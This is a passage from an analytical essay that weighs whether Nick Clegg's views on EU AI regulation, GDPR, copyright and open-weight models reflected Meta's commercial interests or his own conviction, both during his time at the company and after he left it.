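Money explains more of the gap in large models. Clegg estimated at Chatham House that Meta was spending about $40 billion on AI data capacity in 2024. Mistral had raised €105 million after its launch in 2023. A start-up's early funding isn't quite comparable to a giant's annual spending, but the difference is more than three hundredfold, too large for savings on paperwork to close. Jason Walsh, an Irish technology columnist, made a similar argument in *Meta's Clegg tries to shame EU into dismantling consumer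 protections* (2024), blaming what he called a capital strike by investors and a lazy reliance on American technology.

Compliance is a greater burden for small companies. If following the Act cost a developer €1 million, that would be about 1% of the money Mistral had raised, but only about 0.003% of Meta's spending on data capacity. The Act's separate top tier and its exemption for open-source models reduce this disadvantage.

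The UK is a rough comparison for the EU because it has no equivalent of the AI Act. By Clegg's account, it is no better than the EU at producing large models. *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* quotes him telling City AM that "no one in their right mind" would train a foundation model there. In 2026 he blamed high energy costs and the country's copyright and content rules, according to The PIE News. Earlier, at Chatham House, he counted one developer in France, one in Germany and basically none in the UK, apparently leaving out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Being outside the AI Act has evidently not been enough to create a British rival to OpenAI. The comparison is of little use for judging GDPR, though, because the UK kept that law after Brexit.

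The case against GDPR is stronger. GDPR has applied long enough to have had effects, and it directly governs the data developers want for training. Clegg wrote in 2024 that Meta, Google and others had delayed their AI assistants in Europe, and he blamed Europe's complex and fragmented rules. Such delays mean that Europeans get American products later, but they do not show that European developers would otherwise have built competing ones, and they might even have given those developers some time to catch up. His complaint about the number of data protection authorities also needs qualifying, since a company like Meta deals mainly with one lead authority.

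Vittorio Colao, a former head of Vodafone now at the investment firm General Atlantic, told a conference in Turin in October 2026 that regulation was hindering AI in Europe, but that "we cannot put everything in one bucket". He called GDPR a problem and the AI Act well-intentioned but too complicated to implement (Constantin 2026, *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*). He defended copyright, asking AI companies whether they wanted him to "allow stealing". He was more optimistic than Clegg about funding, because he thought good AI start-ups would still find capital.

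Defenders of the Act argue that clear rules help business. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the Parliament's work on it, told the IAPP conference where Clegg also spoke that the rules gave industry a guideline and a sense of direction. If he is right, a hospital or a bank should be more willing to buy AI when the law sets out what a supplier must do. But the duties that would reassure such customers most are those for high-risk systems, so his claim is as untested as Clegg's. Tudorache's former colleague Brando Benifei thinks Europe has too few rules on liability for harm caused by AI. In an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), he discussed the gaps left when the EU dropped a proposed law on the subject.

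The Act's high-risk rules may matter more for Europe's prospects than its rules for models. They govern applications, which a European company could build on someone else's model, and Clegg has been urging Europe to compete in applications since 2024. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the 2026 amendment only gave Brussels more time. If the Act holds European companies back, the damage is most likely to appear in applications, once the high-risk rules apply.

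## Meta's commercial interests and what changed when he left

Advertising brought in about $160 billion of Meta's $165 billion revenue in 2024, so the company could give away the kind of AI model that its rivals were selling. At Chatham House in September 2024, Clegg said that building a foundation model costs billions, and that most developers recover the money by charging for access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers. According to Chatham House, he said Meta felt it could afford to give Llama away, partly because charging for access was "not crucial to our commercial business model".

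Giving away model weights costs Meta little and can take substantial revenue from its rivals. Suppose a rival charges $10 to process a million tokens. If a free model does the job about as well, and a hosting company can run it for $2, the rival has to cut its price or offer something clearly better. Meta has no such sales to lose, and it needs capable models for its own apps anyway. It also benefits when outside developers find faults in Llama or write software that works with it.

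Meta also had reason to avoid depending on other companies' technology. Its apps reach people through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Clegg told the same audience that those two operating systems were the only "chokepoints" in the modern internet. If developers everywhere built on Llama, Meta would be less likely to depend on a rival's AI too. However, Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest competitors, to ask Meta for permission to use it.

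In public, Clegg talked more about who should control AI. In April 2024 he said it should not stay in the "clammy hands" of a few rich Californian companies, as City AM reported. Meta is itself a rich Californian company, and the argument served its interests. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model does gain some independence from its maker, and Clegg was right that what people type into their own copy of Llama does not go back to Meta.

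### The disputes over European data in 2024

European privacy law affected Meta's plans more directly than the EU AI Act did. At Chatham House, Clegg compared an AI model without data to a car without fuel. Meta has a great deal of data in its European users' public posts. In spring 2024 it told those users it would start training on adults' posts from Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission.

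Clegg's tone changed at about the same time. Early in June, before the pause, he mildly asked regulators to apply the AI Act in line with international arrangements. After it, he published his complaint about 77 new digital laws. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. The European elections also took place that June, and a new Commission was about to set its priorities, so it was a natural time to write about Europe's competitiveness.

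| Date | Meta | Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Pauses training on European users' posts | Asks for consistent enforcement, then criticises the number of EU digital laws |
| July 2024 | Says it will withhold multimodal Llama models from the EU | – |
| August 2024 | Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek criticise EU rules in The Economist | – |
| September 2024 | Coordinates an open letter on EU data rules | Calls EU decisions on training data "perverse" |
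| December 2024 | – | Warns that Europe could become a "museum continent" |
| March to May 2025 | Launches its assistant in the EU and starts the delayed training | Now outside Meta, opposes a consent rule for copyrighted work |
| July 2025 | Refuses to sign the code of practice | No known comment |

A multimodal model handles images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its difficulty was with how GDPR applied to training data, not with the AI Act. Yet it planned to release the models in the UK, which had almost the same data law.

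When the models came out that September, their licence did not allow EU companies or residents to use them directly, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta's restriction was a good reason for European companies not to rely on "the generosity of strangers", as Clegg put it in Dublin three months later.

Zuckerberg made Meta's case in August with Daniel Ek, chief executive of the Swedish streaming company Spotify. They complained that regulators had told Meta to delay its training because the regulators could not agree on how to proceed, not because Meta had broken any law. In September Meta coordinated an open letter signed by several dozen companies, researchers and industry bodies, including Ericsson and Spotify. The signatories asked for quick, clear and consistent decisions that would let developers train on European data. Meta had allies in European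 industry, but the letter is weak evidence of independent opinion, since Meta organised it and its main request would have let Meta's own plan proceed.

Meta spends more on lobbying the EU than any other technology company. In 2025 it declared costs of about €10 million a year in the EU's transparency register, where companies report their own figures. The total covers lobbying on every EU law that affects Meta, including those on advertising and online content, so the register does not show how much it spent on AI.

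Most of what Meta had held back reached Europe without any change to GDPR. The company launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after the American launch and at first only for text. In May it began training on Europeans' public posts, after it had revised its notices and objection form for the Irish regulator and a court in Cologne had refused to stop it. Regulators had delayed this training by 11 months, a long time in AI, but had not banned it, although Clegg had told Chatham House that the EU "appears to have said that we're not allowed to do that". The restriction on multimodal models lasted longer, and Meta repeated it in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

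A year later, Meta released a new model in Europe without delay. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the Irish research group AIAL, gives the model's publication date as 8 April 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, gives the same date for the model's release on the EU market. By then, the Act's duties for new general-purpose models had applied for eight months. This is only one model, but those duties evidently did not prevent its release in Europe.

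### Kaplan's refusal of the code

In July 2025, six months after Clegg left Meta, his successor, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's code of practice. Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted that it would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

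Most of Meta's rivals signed the code, including OpenAI and Google. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow European AI, but signed anyway. Only Meta refused the whole code over such doubts. Its business may help explain the refusal. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it has less to gain from signing than a company that sells AI to European banks and hospitals and can use its signature to reassure them. Signatories also commit to keep managing serious risks after release, which is harder once people have downloaded a model's weights.

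Meta had still not signed in October 2026, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). But Meta's summary for Muse Spark shows that the company is doing at least some of what the law requires.

### Clegg and Meta since January 2025

Clegg has stayed closest to Meta on copyright. When he said in May 2025 that requiring copyright holders' consent for AI training would kill the British AI industry, Meta was defending a lawsuit in an American court over training its AI on books without their authors' permission. The judge ruled in Meta's favour the next month, although he warned that such training would often be illegal. By April 2026 Clegg had softened his tone, though he still did not support a consent rule. He told City AM that siding with publishers and musicians was "a perfectly logical decision" for a government, but that a country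 that did so would never attract developers of large language models.

Meta has changed its position on open-weight models more than Clegg has. It released Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026. That same month, Clegg was still recommending open models, even though he thought the leading ones were now all Chinese. He would have been unlikely to give that advice as Meta's president of global affairs. He said he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using the Chinese models, because people could run them on their own computers and adapt them as they liked.

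Zuckerberg returned to the cause in August with a 6,500-word essay. He argued, much as Clegg had in 2024, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He also opposed restrictions on foreign open models, but wanted American models to be the best in the world. Nolan suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

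On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that many developers can use it for free under "limited commercial terms". But three days earlier Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Constantin's *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, as saying "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

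Wang gave safety as one of his reasons. While at Meta, Clegg had argued that openness made models safer, and he had dismissed Wendy Hall's warning about releasing a model that nobody could control. Meta now accepts a milder version of her point for its best models. It also has a commercial reason to keep them closed. It now offers developers its own API, much like the businesses Clegg had contrasted it with, and free copies of a model can draw away customers who would otherwise pay for access.

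Constantin notes that Meta's division between open and closed models matches the AI Act's exemption for open-source models that don't pose a systemic risk. The exemption may encourage Meta to open its weaker models, but it cannot explain why Muse Wonder stays closed. If Muse Wonder poses a systemic risk, Meta has the same duties under the Act whether or not it publishes the weights.

Clegg and Meta differ most over dependence on American technology. Clegg had warned about it at Chatham House, but he offered Llama as a remedy, since a government could run it for sensitive work without sending data to Meta. By April 2026 he wanted European companies to develop AI themselves and "not have it driven, once again, by American players", as The PIE News quoted him. Dunn (2026) reported in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* that Clegg's time in Silicon Valley had left him "somewhat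 radicalised" on the subject. Wang, by contrast, expects most of the world's AI to run on open models and thinks those models should be American.

Clegg and Zuckerberg also disagree about outside standards for AI laboratories. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokers. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then discussed setting one up, while Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Two days after that report, Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He thought the threat of legal liability already pushed companies towards this, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The following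 week, Clegg said at HumanX that voluntary action by the laboratories would not work.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, went further, writing that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated a voluntary AI pledge that Trump was promoting. Khanna complained that the pledge had no penalties or timeline. He is a critic of the industry, and his short post gives no evidence that Zuckerberg drafted the pledge.

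Zuckerberg may have had a competitive reason to resist a standards body. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that industry would run either of the regulators under consideration, so Meta's rivals might have helped write its rules. Clegg's call for baseline standards did not amount to support for that plan, but it is much closer than Zuckerberg's position to what Clegg proposed for Meta in 2023.

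### His new interests

Clegg's departure from Meta is a weaker test of his sincerity because he stayed in the industry. He became a general partner at the investment firm Hiro Capital, joined the board of Nscale, which builds data centres, and took an advisory role at Efekta, an education company. He has also invested in a Paris laboratory that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is setting up to work on successors to large language models.

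Several of his recent opinions suit these companies. Nscale plans to build what it calls the largest UK sovereign AI data centre, in Essex, and could profit if British organisations ran open models on British computers, as Clegg recommends. His advice that Europe should concentrate on world models favours LeCun's laboratory. His call for baseline standards could also benefit Nscale, which builds data centres, because he presented the standards as an answer to a public backlash that was stopping data centre projects.

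These companies also don't fit neatly with Clegg's talk of sovereignty. Dunn traced Nscale's ultimate ownership to an Australian company and Efekta's to a Swiss one, and the American chipmaker Nvidia backed Nscale's latest $2 billion fundraising. Clegg answers that people need to "grow up" about what being British means in technology. That is a reasonable view of a small country's options, but it also suits his position as a director of Nscale.

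He may still have a financial interest in Meta too. He sold almost $19 million worth of its shares while he worked there, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's president of global affairs*, which cited the Guardian. He still held a substantial number when he announced his departure, and it is not publicly known whether he has kept them. Personal loyalty may also influence him. He told Thought Economics that most of the people he had worked with in Silicon Valley took difficult questions far more seriously than outsiders assumed. But he also said, in Thought Economics' *How to Save the Internet*, that although platforms would complain about regulation, they "exist to serve society".

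### Employer's interest, conviction or selection

Some of Clegg's opinions changed after he left Meta. If he had merely been voicing the company's interests, at least the opinions that no longer served him should have changed. At Meta he offered the company's own model as a way to reduce dependence on Californian AI, whereas he now also wants Europe to back its own laboratories. He also wants companies to disclose more about training than Meta did when he represented it. The timing of his complaints also suggests that his job influenced him. He complained most about training data in 2024, when regulators were holding up Meta's plans for it. At HumanX in 2026, he listed GDPR as only one of Europe's problems and thought the main ones were capital and a fragmented market.

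But Clegg kept many of his views after leaving Meta. He still opposes a consent rule for copyrighted work, criticises the AI Act and dismisses fears of extinction, as Lester reported in October 2026. His support for open-weight models is the best evidence of conviction, because he kept recommending them when Meta was keeping its newest model closed, and he was willing to send users to Meta's Chinese competitors. His seat on Nscale's board gives him a new reason to recommend open-weight models, which weakens this evidence. Still, he had made the same argument for years before he joined the board, so conviction is the simpler explanation.

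Meta might also have hired Clegg because he already shared its general outlook. His opinions on large language models cannot have been the reason, since he joined in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He was deputy prime minister when Google bought DeepMind, a leading British AI company, in 2014. He raised no objection, and when Dunn asked whether he regretted that, he said no. So he was comfortable with American ownership of British technology before any American technology company employed him. Zuckerberg had also worked with him for more than three years before promoting him in 2022, long enough to know whether they agreed.

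Clegg probably said most of what he did about open models and exaggerated fears of AI because he believed it, and Meta may well have valued him partly for that conviction. Meta's interests better explain what he chose to emphasise, especially when he attacked European data rules in 2024 and when, while at Meta, he regularly presented Llama as the answer to Europe's dependence on American companies.
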